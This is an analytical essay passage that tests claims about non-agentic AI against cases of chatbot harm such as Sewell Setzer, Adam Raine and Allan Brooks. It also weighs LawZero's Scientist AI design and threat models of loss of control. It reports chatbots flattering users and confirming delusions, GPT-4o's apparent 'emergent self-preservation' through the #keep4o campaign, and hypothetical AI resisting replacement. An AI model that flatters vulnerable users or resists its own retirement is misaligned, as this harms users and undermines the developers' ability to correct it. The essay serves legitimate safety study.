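ChatGPT with GPT-4o was never strictly a chat-only system. OpenAI's May 2024 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, lists answers from the web, data analysis, photo and file uploads, custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, and memory. Shivam (2024) reported in *OpenAI makes ChatGPT-4o's advanced tools available to users in free tier* that by 30 May every free user had all of these except memory, which came later.

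The Character.AI app that Sewell Setzer used from April 2023 to February 2024 was simpler. Users could create Characters by writing a name, a greeting and a description. His mother, Megan Garcia, mentions no tool that searched the web or ran code in her account of his use. She told senators that the platform also had no mechanism to notify an adult (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*).

| Feature | Character.AI, 2023–24 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o, 2024–25 | Known part in the harm |
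|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | None described | Yes | None |
| Running code | None described | Yes | Brooks ran code with ChatGPT's guidance |
| Image input | None described | Yes | Adam Raine uploaded an image on the night he died |
| Memory between chats | Unclear | Yes, with later upgrades | The Raines allege that it made replies more personal |
| Alerts to other people | None | Could not report a conversation | Plaintiffs object that there were none |

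Notifications do not seem to have mattered either. In the cases described so far, the user opened the conversation. Even Michael Lines had logged back in himself before ChatGPT allegedly tried to draw him back into his delusion.

Apart from memory, the tools made little difference in these cases. Image input gave ChatGPT more information but no new way to act. Running code probably made Brooks's theory look tested, but invented results could have impressed him just as much. This conclusion is provisional because OpenAI filed the full Raine transcripts under seal, and a tool may have played a part that outsiders cannot see.

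### Acting through users

Bengio and colleagues hold that even an isolated AI has some affordances through its human operators. A chatbot has them through its users, some of whom did a great deal on its advice. Brooks wrote to security agencies, Torres changed the drugs he was taking, and Joe Alary bought expensive computing equipment. The users did these things themselves, though software with access to an email account and a payment card could have done much of this directly.

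A software tool carries out a valid command every time, but a person may refuse, misunderstand or lose interest. Nine days passed between Brooks's first question about pi and his first warnings to the authorities. A chatbot can therefore do little through a user in any one conversation, unless the user has come to trust it more than anyone else.

Nobody calls a novel an agent, although it too affects the world through its readers. A chatbot differs from a novel in its affordances, which Bengio and colleagues also describe as degrees of freedom, meaning how much room a system has to choose among outputs. A printed novel has no such freedom, because it gives every reader the same words. A chatbot can produce an enormous number of different replies, depending on what the user has just written.

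How much a system can achieve through people also depends on its intelligence, particularly its skill at persuasion. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation that found GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, at least as persuasive as humans. They also wrote in February 2025 that the leading dialogue systems could plan effectively only a fairly small number of steps ahead. ChatGPT could therefore be convincing on almost any subject, but it probably could not plan a campaign of influence over months. There is less evidence about Character.AI's models, although Sewell's journal shows that one Character was convincing enough for him to fall in love with it.

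### Preferences from rewards and from roles

ChatGPT meets the paper's test for goal-directedness fairly clearly. Bengio and colleagues say that RLHF typically gives a language model preferences about its environment. A user's approval is an outcome in that environment, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o with reward signals that favoured approval. Such a preference need not extend far into the future to cause harm, since the experiments with simulated users produced harmful behaviour by rewarding results only a turn or two later.

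The evidence for Character.AI is less direct. Garcia testified that the company used children's conversations to train its models, but she did not say what that training rewarded. Companies typically use RLHF, but that is not enough to establish that Character.AI did.

Imitation can also produce goal-directed behavior. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained on human writing may infer that a certain type of person would have a certain goal, and then write words that enact it. A Character in love with a user is that type of person, and its description maintains the role from one message to the next. The Character's request that Sewell stay faithful fits this pattern. It is still unclear whether such a goal belongs to the model or only to the role it is playing. But the answer matters less for this classification, because Bengio and colleagues accept that even a model with no preferences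 of its own can be used in a goal-directed way.

Garcia's testimony puts more weight on the company's goals. She said the company designed its chatbots to encourage long conversations, and she quoted co-founder Noam Shazeer's remark that the aim was to "replace your mom" rather than Google. If she is right, the company could be more culpable, but a product does not automatically share its maker's aim. A cigarette has no preferences, even though tobacco companies want people to keep smoking. A chatbot would share its maker's aim only if its training or instructions had made it favour replies that keep the user talking.

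### What memory and long conversations add

According to Bengio and colleagues, pursuing a goal requires a persistent state, a record of what the system has chosen to value. They explain that their non-agentic design could become an agent if its outputs and new observations were fed back into the next query. Ordinary chatbots already work this way, since the model receives its earlier replies at every turn. A long conversation can therefore add to a chatbot's agency even though its weights never change. Mehta and colleagues found this kind of carry-over in the chat logs of delusional users.

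Memory extends that state from one conversation to the next. In the first version, as Willison explained in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, OpenAI's hidden instructions described a tool called "bio". When the model addressed a message to this tool, the software saved the text and showed it to the model in future conversations. So ChatGPT did have a tool that acted on its output, but the tool changed only ChatGPT's own later input.

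The release dates of ChatGPT's memory features limit what memory can explain. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, later updated), saved memories reached free users in September 2024, when Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly. On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations and so, as Willison put it, behave as if it recalled them. Adam died the next day, so only saved memories are likely to have mattered in his case. Brooks's spiral began in May, when subscribers had the fuller version. By August, when Soelberg killed his mother, free users had a limited form of it too.

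OpenAI's post suggests two ways memory could have made things worse. First, the company said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless users asked it to. If that worked, ChatGPT could have carried a user's trust and favorite theories into a new conversation while leaving out the symptoms that called for caution. Second, deleting a conversation did not delete the memories saved from it, so a user who wanted a fresh start had to clear those separately or use a temporary chat.

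Garcia also blamed a "sophisticated memory" for her son's attachment, but Character.AI may not have added its memory features until after his death. *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature* (Wang, 2025) reported that the company introduced chat memories for all users in May 2025, more than a year after Sewell died. Subscribers already had other memory features, and Garcia says the company charged her son a fee, so he may have had one of them if it existed by then. Otherwise, a Character probably seemed continuous because of its fixed description and the conversation itself.

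### Which claim the cases count against

Both chatbots were weakly agentic by the definition that proponents of non-agentic AI use. They could do little except through their users and had little ability to plan, but they had some preferences about how users responded. The evidence for those preferences is stronger for ChatGPT.

This counts against the tool claim, the idea that removing an AI's tools is enough to remove its agency. Sewell's case comes closest to a clean test, because no tool seems to have played a part in it. A chatbot can favour some responses from its user and get them using only words, which refutes the tool claim. The harm alone does not refute it, since a system with no agency could also hurt somebody, much as the simulated chatbot that made up claims at random misled its users. But the harm shows why the question matters in practice, because a developer who checked only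 for tools would have judged these products to have no agency and might have skipped tests that the products needed.

These cases count much less against the narrow claim, which concerns loss of control over systems without agency. The chatbots had agency and remained under their makers' control. Their agency also makes them poor counterexamples to the broad claim.

However, more agency did not always mean more harm. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o and had at least as many tools, yet it behaved much better in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues. The behaviour a chatbot's training favoured seems to have mattered more than its overall agency. Bengio could reply that a capable agent with better goals is still dangerous because those goals may fail in a new situation. That may be true, but the chatbot cases don't test it.

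### A rival way of grading agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how;
- directness of impact, the degree to which it affects the world without a human in between;
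- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if built to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions build on one another or look far ahead.

The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user has to choose the search terms, read the papers and write the summary, while a more agentic system needs only the topic.

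The chatbots score low on long-term planning but high on underspecification, because nobody specified which words would comfort a lonely teenager or impress an amateur mathematician. ChatGPT scores higher than Character.AI on goal-directedness, because users' ratings are a quantifiable objective and a Character's love for someone is not. But Chan and colleagues also discuss "emergent agency", which nobody deliberately builds in. One of their examples is a language model's ability to simulate the people whose writing it learned from, which gives the Characters some agency too.

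Directness of impact is harder to judge. If only effects outside the conversation count, the score is low, because Brooks sent the warnings and Soelberg did the killing. If changes to a user's beliefs also count, it is much higher, because ChatGPT's messages reached Brooks without going through anyone else. The second reading seems better for these cases. A human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can check what the system produces, and Brooks, who could not check the mathematics, kept asking ChatGPT whether it was right. Chan and colleagues do not settle the matter, but they include changes to people's minds among the harms they expect from more agentic systems. They warn that recommendation algorithms trained for long-term results have an incentive to alter users' preferences and beliefs.

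The rival account therefore also gives the chatbots some agency, though less if the user counts as a human intermediary. The accounts differ more on which systems qualify as agents. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adapts the same four characteristics and uses a combination of them "to some significant degree" as its standard. A chatbot that plans little and acts through its user might well not meet that standard, in which case the chatbot cases would look more like harm without agency and count more heavily against the broad claim.

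The claim about tools fails on either account. Removing a chatbot's tools makes its impact less direct but leaves its underspecification and goal-directedness largely unchanged. The agreement between the two accounts is only modest confirmation, because they are related. David Krueger co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Bengio and colleagues built on his work for their three pillars.

Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from people. They compare developers to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. By that reasoning, neither company could escape responsibility by calling its chatbot agentic.

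### Is the explanation unfalsifiable?

If people call a system agentic whenever it turns out to be harmful, no harm could ever count against the view that non-agentic AI is safe. That worry is reasonable here because the definition is so broad. Anything that talks to people has some affordances, and a chatbot can acquire goals from being rewarded or from imitating people, which are the usual ways of training one. By this definition, nearly every commercial chatbot is weakly agentic, even in the great majority of conversations that do no harm, so calling a chatbot agentic doesn't by itself explain why Brooks's conversation went wrong when most others did not.

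Bengio and his co-authors published the definition in February 2025, before OpenAI's April update, Adam Raine's death and Brooks's spiral, so they can reply that they did not invent it to deal with these cases. By then they had already applied it to RLHF and to isolated systems, and Chan and colleagues had warned about recommendation algorithms two years earlier.

The reply is good but incomplete. Sewell's death and his mother's lawsuit came before the 2025 paper, so the paper cannot have anticipated his case. Bengio and his co-authors had already settled what would count as a goal, but they did not attribute sycophancy to "learned implicit agency" until 2026, after the harms were widely known.

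A better defence is that the explanation can be tested. Researchers could rate several versions of a chatbot on each pillar, using only training records and product documents, before looking at how those versions treat vulnerable users. If learned goals explain the harm, versions trained to give more weight to users' approval should steer people more, even with identical tools, and removing web search and code execution without changing the training should make little difference.

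OpenAI is in the best position to run these tests, since it compared many candidate versions before the April update. The first prediction is more important, but confirming it would only give the explanation limited support, because people who don't use the idea of agency would also expect a chatbot rewarded for approval to seek approval. There would be strong evidence against the explanation if a model steered just as much when its training had never depended on anyone's reaction and it started afresh with every question.

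## Would an AI that only estimates probabilities have done the same harm?

LawZero intends Scientist AI to learn without regard to anyone's reactions and to keep no memory between questions. The system is unfinished, so any comparison with ChatGPT and Character.AI must be based on its design. On paper, the design removes most of what made those chatbots flatter people. It does much less for someone in a crisis, and a company could undo many of the benefits by changing the software around the model.

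### What Bengio and LawZero say about flattery

Bengio complained about chatbots' sycophancy on a podcast in December 2025. He said they gave him only positive feedback on his work until he hid that it was his. "If it knows it's me, it wants to please me," he explained (Panda, 2025, *'It is sycophantic, it's going to lie,' said AI godfather Yoshua Bengio*).

In his September 2026 essay, Bengio writes that the consequences of flattery are sometimes tragic, citing a CBC report on lawsuits against OpenAI over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

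In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that the predictor should not learn to give "answers that users want to hear". They want this mainly to keep unintended goals out of the model, and protecting vulnerable users would be a side benefit. LawZero also plans to use Scientist AI for research and for overseeing other AI systems, which are very different uses from companionship or counselling.

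### Which causes the design removes

| Cause found in the cases | What Scientist AI changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for approval | Training rewards fit with the evidence | Another model, trained on approval, could word the answers |
| Human-like persona | The output is a probability with supporting statements | A company could add a name and a manner |
| Claims of feeling | The training data treat such claims as things people wrote | Users may still imagine feelings |
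| Memory and long conversations | The predictor keeps no record between questions | Other software could feed earlier answers back in |
| Selective validation | The answer averages over competing explanations | Users choose what to ask |
| Weak response to a crisis | A guardrail can withhold an answer | Somebody still has to help the user |

The change of training objective matters most. For a given set of data and starting assumptions, Bayes' rule fixes one probability for each statement. A 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues proposes an objective whose single best solution is to output those probabilities, so a flattering answer counts as an error. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 1% chance of being true. Under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, a model that answers 1% has an expected penalty of 0.056, while one that answers 60% to please the user has an expected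 penalty of 0.91, about 16 times higher. Under RLHF, the second answer could earn the higher reward.

In practice, training only approaches the best solution. Bengio and colleagues argue that training with more computing power would bring Scientist AI closer to it, but tends to make current systems more prone to deception.

Scientist AI is meant to separate what people say from what is true, so it should not take on a persona or claim to have feelings. An ordinary language model trained on love letters learns to write them. Scientist AI would learn from the same letters that certain people wrote certain words, and would try to explain why. If a user asked whether it had feelings, it should return a probability, as it would for any other statement. Bengio and colleagues also warn that people readily see consciousness in agents, and that some might give an AI a drive for self-preservation just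 to make it more human-like. They were worried about loss of control, but people's readiness to see consciousness in AI probably also helped users become attached to chatbots.

Mehta and colleagues found in the chat logs that a chatbot's earlier endorsements of a delusion made further ones more likely. A probability estimator with no memory of earlier answers would break this cycle. A user could restore part of it by pasting old answers into a new question, but the effect should be weaker because the model would assess those answers as claims rather than continue them as a role.

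Selective validation is harder to eliminate. The simulations of flattering chatbots showed that a system can mislead people while reporting only true facts. LawZero describes a generator that proposes explanations and a neutral estimator that checks them. The final probability averages over several proposals, so one convenient fact should not decide it. The user may also see some of the explanations. Training favours those that help predict the data, whether or not they please anyone, but a short list can still omit something the user needs to know.

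### Asking about a new mathematics

A user like Allan Brooks, with no mathematical training, might believe his theory breaks modern encryption and, with a chatbot's help, run a program that cracks a test message. If he then asks whether he has made a great discovery, a chatbot trained on users' approval is likely to say yes and praise his originality.

Scientist AI would first record that the user made the claim. Bengio and colleagues also require it to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever somebody asserts X. In an April 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that if many people claim the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they share a false belief. In the user's case, the test message may have had a very weak key, or the chatbot may have invented the result.

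Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million amateur claims of this kind is correct, and that a successful test is ten times as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. The test then raises the probability to about one in 100,000, so the system would answer 0.001%. It might add that the test key was much shorter than real ones and that no independent expert had reproduced the result.

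An AI that only estimates probabilities should give the same answer if the user asks again. People repeat a question about equally often whether their theory is right or wrong, so the repetition is not evidence. But repeatedly asking a flattering chatbot can do great damage. If the user treats each agreeable reply as independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, like each misleading fact in the simulations, forty replies would raise his estimate that the theory is right from one in 100,000 to more than 99%. Brooks asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion more than forty times.

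Scientist AI should still change its answer when it gets good evidence. If independent cryptographers used the theory to break a full-strength key, the probability it assigns to the theory should rise sharply. A chatbot that had only learned to disagree with people might still reject the theory.

Users can already get some of this benefit by changing how they ask. Brooks got a sound assessment from Gemini once he described his theory neutrally, and Bengio got better feedback by hiding that the work was his. A working paper by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in Fortune (2026), found that a chatbot is less sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. All three methods make the user's hopes less prominent. Scientist AI could still use the author's identity as evidence, since an expert's claim about encryption deserves more weight than an amateur's. But it would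 not be rewarded for pleasing either of them.

Vague claims would cause more trouble. Brooks also thought that numbers might change over time. This could mean that measured quantities change, which is true, or that seven will one day stop being prime, which is false. A model that gave the true reading a 40% probability might answer "40%". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio presents this kind of hedging as a safety feature, because uncertainty about harm should lead the system to reject a request. But a hopeful amateur could take 40% as strong support for the grander reading. The system would have to explain which readings it had considered or decline to answer. Bengio does want it to estimate how far it can trust its answers and to reject questions it can't answer reliably.

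### Harms that would remain

Accurate information can be dangerous to someone in a crisis. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide, and good calibration would not make such an answer safer. The design relies on its guardrail to block answers like this. In the version that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026, designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language, and the predictor estimates its probability twice, once assuming that the system releases the answer and once assuming that it doesn't. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm (the natural logarithm of the odds) by at least a set threshold, the system gives no prediction.

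Under this rule, the guardrail could allow too much added risk for the people already in most danger, unless designers set a lower threshold for them. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds would rise by 0.70. It would release an answer that raised the chance from 30% to 36%, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.27, although that answer adds six times as many percentage points of risk.

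Small risks can also build up over a long conversation. If each of 100 replies raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects added up, no single reply would reach the threshold, but together they would multiply the odds by about 148. Bengio and colleagues recognize that individually acceptable answers can combine in this way and suggest, as one remedy, dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

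The guardrail would need the history of the conversation to detect the build-up, and the 2026 design allows this but does not require it. Without that history, the guardrail could fail as OpenAI's moderation software did on the night Adam died. A system that protects people may therefore need memory, even though memory can also help sustain a delusion.

The guardrail's calculation also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding is itself risky. A conversation with a suicidal teenager is such a case, because he may take silence as rejection. When an answer is blocked, the surrounding software could connect him with a crisis line or a counsellor, but even with good probability estimates, somebody would have to design, staff and test that service.

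People might also rely too much on a system that was usually right. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten of the claims it rated at 90% would be false, and a user who had stopped checking would believe those too. Bengio and colleagues concede that the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries after a finite amount of training. A user with a private theory of reality is likely to ask some of these. Accuracy also would not make up for the company people may lose by asking a machine instead of a friend.

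Users could also mislead themselves with a series of true answers. Someone who thinks he is an unrecognized genius might ask whether Michael Faraday had little schooling, whether experts have rejected ideas that later proved correct, and whether intelligence agencies watch some researchers. The correct probability is high for all three, and together the answers may seem to confirm his story. A predictor without memory cannot detect the pattern. Software that kept the history could show him that he had never asked whether his own theory was right, and answer that question. Its designers would then be deciding what he should hear, so they would need to publish the rule for adding answers that users didn't ask for.

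Some predictions affect whether they come true, so accuracy alone can't always determine which answer to give. Suppose a man who has cut off his brother asks whether they will be speaking again by the end of the year. He may give up if the system answers 10% and call his brother if it answers 80%, so either answer could turn out to be about right.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem with counterfactual queries, which ask the model to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. If the answer in that imagined world were 30%, the model could not steer the man by choosing a more convenient number. But he would still read "30%" and might decide not to call. They also suggested withholding predictions whose influence would be unethical, such as ones that could sway an election.

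In the 2026 version, the surrounding software instead chooses among the predictions that would come true, using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the prediction with the lower risk of harm. If the designers counted isolation as a harm, the software would probably give the man the 80% prediction. The people who wrote the rules would then be influencing his relationship with his brother, even if the choice seems kind.

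The easiest way to bring back the original harms would be for a company to put a friendly chatbot between the user and the predictor and train the chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. When the predictor returned a probability of 0.001%, the chatbot could tell the user that every pioneer faces long odds. A company could also use the predictor itself to choose the flattery. It could generate a thousand draft replies, have the predictor estimate how likely each was to bring the user back the next day, and send the one with the highest probability. Every estimate would be honest, and more accurate estimates would make the product better at keeping people talking.

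Bengio plans to use much the same method for a better purpose. He told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could build an agent by using the predictor to estimate which actions would safely achieve a user's goal. His safety guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, and a company that set out to maximize return visits would be pursuing its own explicit goal.

The requirement for explicit, audited rules gives some protection. The acceptable rules that Bengio and colleagues list concern accuracy and safety, and tuning an interface for users' approval would hardly fit among them. But their safety argument assumes that this requirement is met, and nothing inside the predictor enforces it. The guardrail could block the worst replies only if the company kept it on and had it check for delusion and dependence.

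### How much of the system exists

Bengio said in April 2026 that LawZero planned to train a rough first version soon, but that the mathematical guarantees probably would not apply to it. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It would also fine-tune existing open models. Fine-tuning gives up the guarantees but could quickly show whether honesty improves without a loss of ability.

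LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. In September, LawZero (2026) reported that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to developing Scientist AI. One experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models, rather than Scientist AI, can detect disturbances in their own internal activity.

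Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* mentions AI psychosis among the harms of current systems and reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for other AI systems.

LawZero could test such a guardrail on the chatbot cases long before Scientist AI is offered to the public. It could run the guardrail on Brooks's transcript, as Steven Adler did with OpenAI's safety tools, and record which replies would have been blocked. It would also need to run the guardrail on ordinary conversations to count false alarms. The test could not show how Brooks would have reacted to a blocked reply, because his later messages responded to the replies he actually received.

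## Are these harms a lesser class of danger?

LawZero designed Scientist AI mainly to prevent loss of control, not to protect chatbot users. That priority makes sense if chatbot harms are the lesser danger. "Lesser" could mean that the worst event would be smaller, or that the expected total harm over the coming years is. The worst events are fairly easy to compare, but comparing totals also requires the probability that people will lose control of an advanced AI, which nobody can estimate reliably.

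### Six measures

| Measure | Chatbot harms so far | Loss of control, as researchers fear it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single event | One or two deaths in the best-known cases | Human extinction |
| People exposed | Hundreds of millions of users and the people around them | Everyone |
| Many failures at once | One faulty model reaches every user, but harm comes person by person | Many copies of a system could act together |
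| Harm to third parties | Less common, sometimes fatal | Most of the victims |
| Resistance to correction | None known from the chatbots, some from their users | Expected from the system itself |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent, but the maker can fix or remove the model | Possibly no way back |

The two dangers differ most in how bad the worst case could be. A chatbot does serious damage by changing what someone believes or does, so the damage is limited by that person's time, money and strength. For ten times as many people to be harmed, chatbots generally have to go wrong with about ten times as many users. A system that people could no longer stop would not have to persuade its victims one by one. Bengio and colleagues add that an AI could run many copies of itself in parallel and pass information between them very quickly, which would give it an advantage over people even if it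 had learned only to imitate them.

A single fault can affect many people at once in either case. OpenAI's April 2025 update reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days. Any injuries would still have been scattered, because the known delusions took days or weeks of conversation to develop and most users never had such conversations. A shared fault is also easier to repair, because engineers can replace one model for every user, unless the system can prevent its own replacement.

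Most people harmed by chatbots were using them, and could in principle have stopped. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions about her, did not have that choice. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT also contributed to two shootings. If people lost control of a powerful AI, most of its victims would be in Adams's position.

### The case for "lesser"

These comparisons give some support to treating chatbot harms as the lesser danger. Each death is permanent, but the fault that may have contributed to it need not continue, because companies could retrain, restrict or remove these chatbots throughout the period. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its April update within days and later trained GPT-5 to flatter people less.

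Nothing in the public record suggests that a chatbot tried to avoid being corrected or replaced. Nobody has reported, for example, that GPT-4o hid its flattery from OpenAI's testers, copied itself to another computer or sabotaged its successor. This is only modest reassurance, because GPT-4o could not plan far ahead and had no tool for interfering with OpenAI's servers. A more capable system might behave differently.

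The ability to withdraw a model also does little good if the company is unwilling to withdraw it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, put it back within days, and took another six months to retire it.

### How users brought GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI then restored the model for paying subscribers.

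*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August to find out what the protesters wanted. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Posts that described losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Some of the resistance was therefore ordinary consumer anger at a company for removing a product without asking.

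The posts came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a larger study, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, also from a small and committed group, of 6,270 accounts. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it and 28% said that no other model was an adequate substitute. The campaign involved a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but it helped change OpenAI's decision.

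OpenAI reduced the risk from GPT-4o while keeping it available. Only subscribers could select it, and by late September ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation. In October Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised to keep it for paying adults, at least for now. OpenAI later decided to retire it. Officials said in internal meetings that this was partly because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision, cited in a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

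OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement on 29 January and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 190 days after it first tried to do so. The company said newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Its public explanation did not mention harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that share of users at about 100,000 people, while To Vima reports that it could be hundreds of thousands.

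Nobody has counted how many people the delay harmed. The Human Line Project told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of delusion it had compiled involved GPT-4o. That is partly to be expected, because GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days.

Withdrawing the model also had drawbacks. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. A former family therapist who was herself attached to the model feared that losing it could lead some users to suicide. If her fear was reasonable, a gradual withdrawal could have been safer than an abrupt one, although it would have left other users exposed to the model's harms for longer.

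### Resistance without a plan

Some researchers see the campaign as a kind of emergent self-preservation, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to produce replies that people liked, people became attached to it, and some fought to keep it. From outside, the model seemed to be defending itself through its users, though the researchers do not mean that it literally had this aim.

A popular television series can survive in much the same way, because viewers protest when a network cancels it. Nothing in the series has to represent the threat of cancellation. By contrast, a system with self-preservation as an instrumental goal would change its behaviour when it learned of a threat. For example, it might become more affectionate before a retirement date or urge users to write to the company.

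The studies of #keep4o cannot rule this out, because they analysed posts on X rather than conversations with GPT-4o. Even a conversation in which GPT-4o supported the campaign would be weak evidence of a plan, since a flattering model would probably agree with any user who wanted to save it. The evidence would be stronger if GPT-4o had raised the subject with users who had shown no interest in it.

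GPT-4o's return therefore weakens the case that these harms are a lesser class of danger, but doesn't overturn it. Users' attachment delayed a correction that OpenAI was still able to make. The delay could have been much longer if most users, or hospitals and schools, had depended on the model.

The retirement was also incomplete, because GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's programming interface. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were using it to train their own replacements. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says that OpenAI will also remove the model from that interface in January 2027. In October, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that campaigners were still active. One of them had proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the adjustable settings that training produces.

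If OpenAI agreed, anyone with suitable hardware could run GPT-4o, and the company could never correct or withdraw those copies. Their owners could still switch them off, so this would fall short of the loss of control that Bengio fears. But it would remove the main reason to think the model's faults are reversible, and it would not require the model to plan anything.

### Small harms that add up

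Comparing single events may also mislead. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which an advanced AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms such as manipulation and loss of trust gradually weaken a society until it cannot withstand a shock it would once have survived.

Jan Kulveit and co-authors describe a related process, gradual disempowerment, which does not require any AI system to seize power. As AI becomes better than people at jobs and at producing culture, it replaces them in the economy and other institutions. Those institutions then depend less on people, so people find it harder to keep them working for human interests.

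Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for early signs of something similar in individual conversations. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment. In the study, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver can still go where they want.

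The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They used the word "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or does afterwards. In conversations rated moderate or severe, they also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

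The table gives some of the rates and what they would mean for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. Sharma and colleagues made that calculation for the first and last rows, and the other two rows use the same assumption.

| Pattern | Share of conversations | At 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
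| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% | 300,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word and to say when to send them. Several later regretted this, and one wrote, "it wasn't me." Other users told Claude they suspected surveillance or claimed to be prophets, and it replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Some people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of such beliefs, so the harm could also reach people who had never used Claude.

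These rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorting beliefs, errors would make up about two thirds of the cases in the table's first row. The study will also have missed real harm, because people who act on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot. The figures cover a single week, and rates for other chatbots could be quite different.

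The study also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June. New Claude models came out around then, but the increase was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential more often than to conversations overall. This was true even when a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower when users had acted against their values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it. Complaints may therefore reveal bad advice more readily than false beliefs, and a company that relies on ratings could miss a growing problem.

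The researchers suggest how individual harms could become a larger one. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone before AI agents replace either group. If those who work with AI increasingly adopt its judgements, important economic and cultural work could drift away from what people value, even though people would still nominally be doing it.

Their data do not show that this is happening. They studied separate conversations, and small harms add up to a social catastrophe only if the harms reinforce one another or damage the institutions that normally correct mistakes. Flattery tends to confirm whatever each user already thinks, so different users might make different mistakes. That would not push society towards any one outcome, but it could make it harder for people to agree on facts, including the fact that an AI system needs correcting. Chatbot harms should not be dismissed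 just because each one is small, since they could accumulate, but that possibility is not yet evidence that they rival loss of control.

### The record of agents with tools

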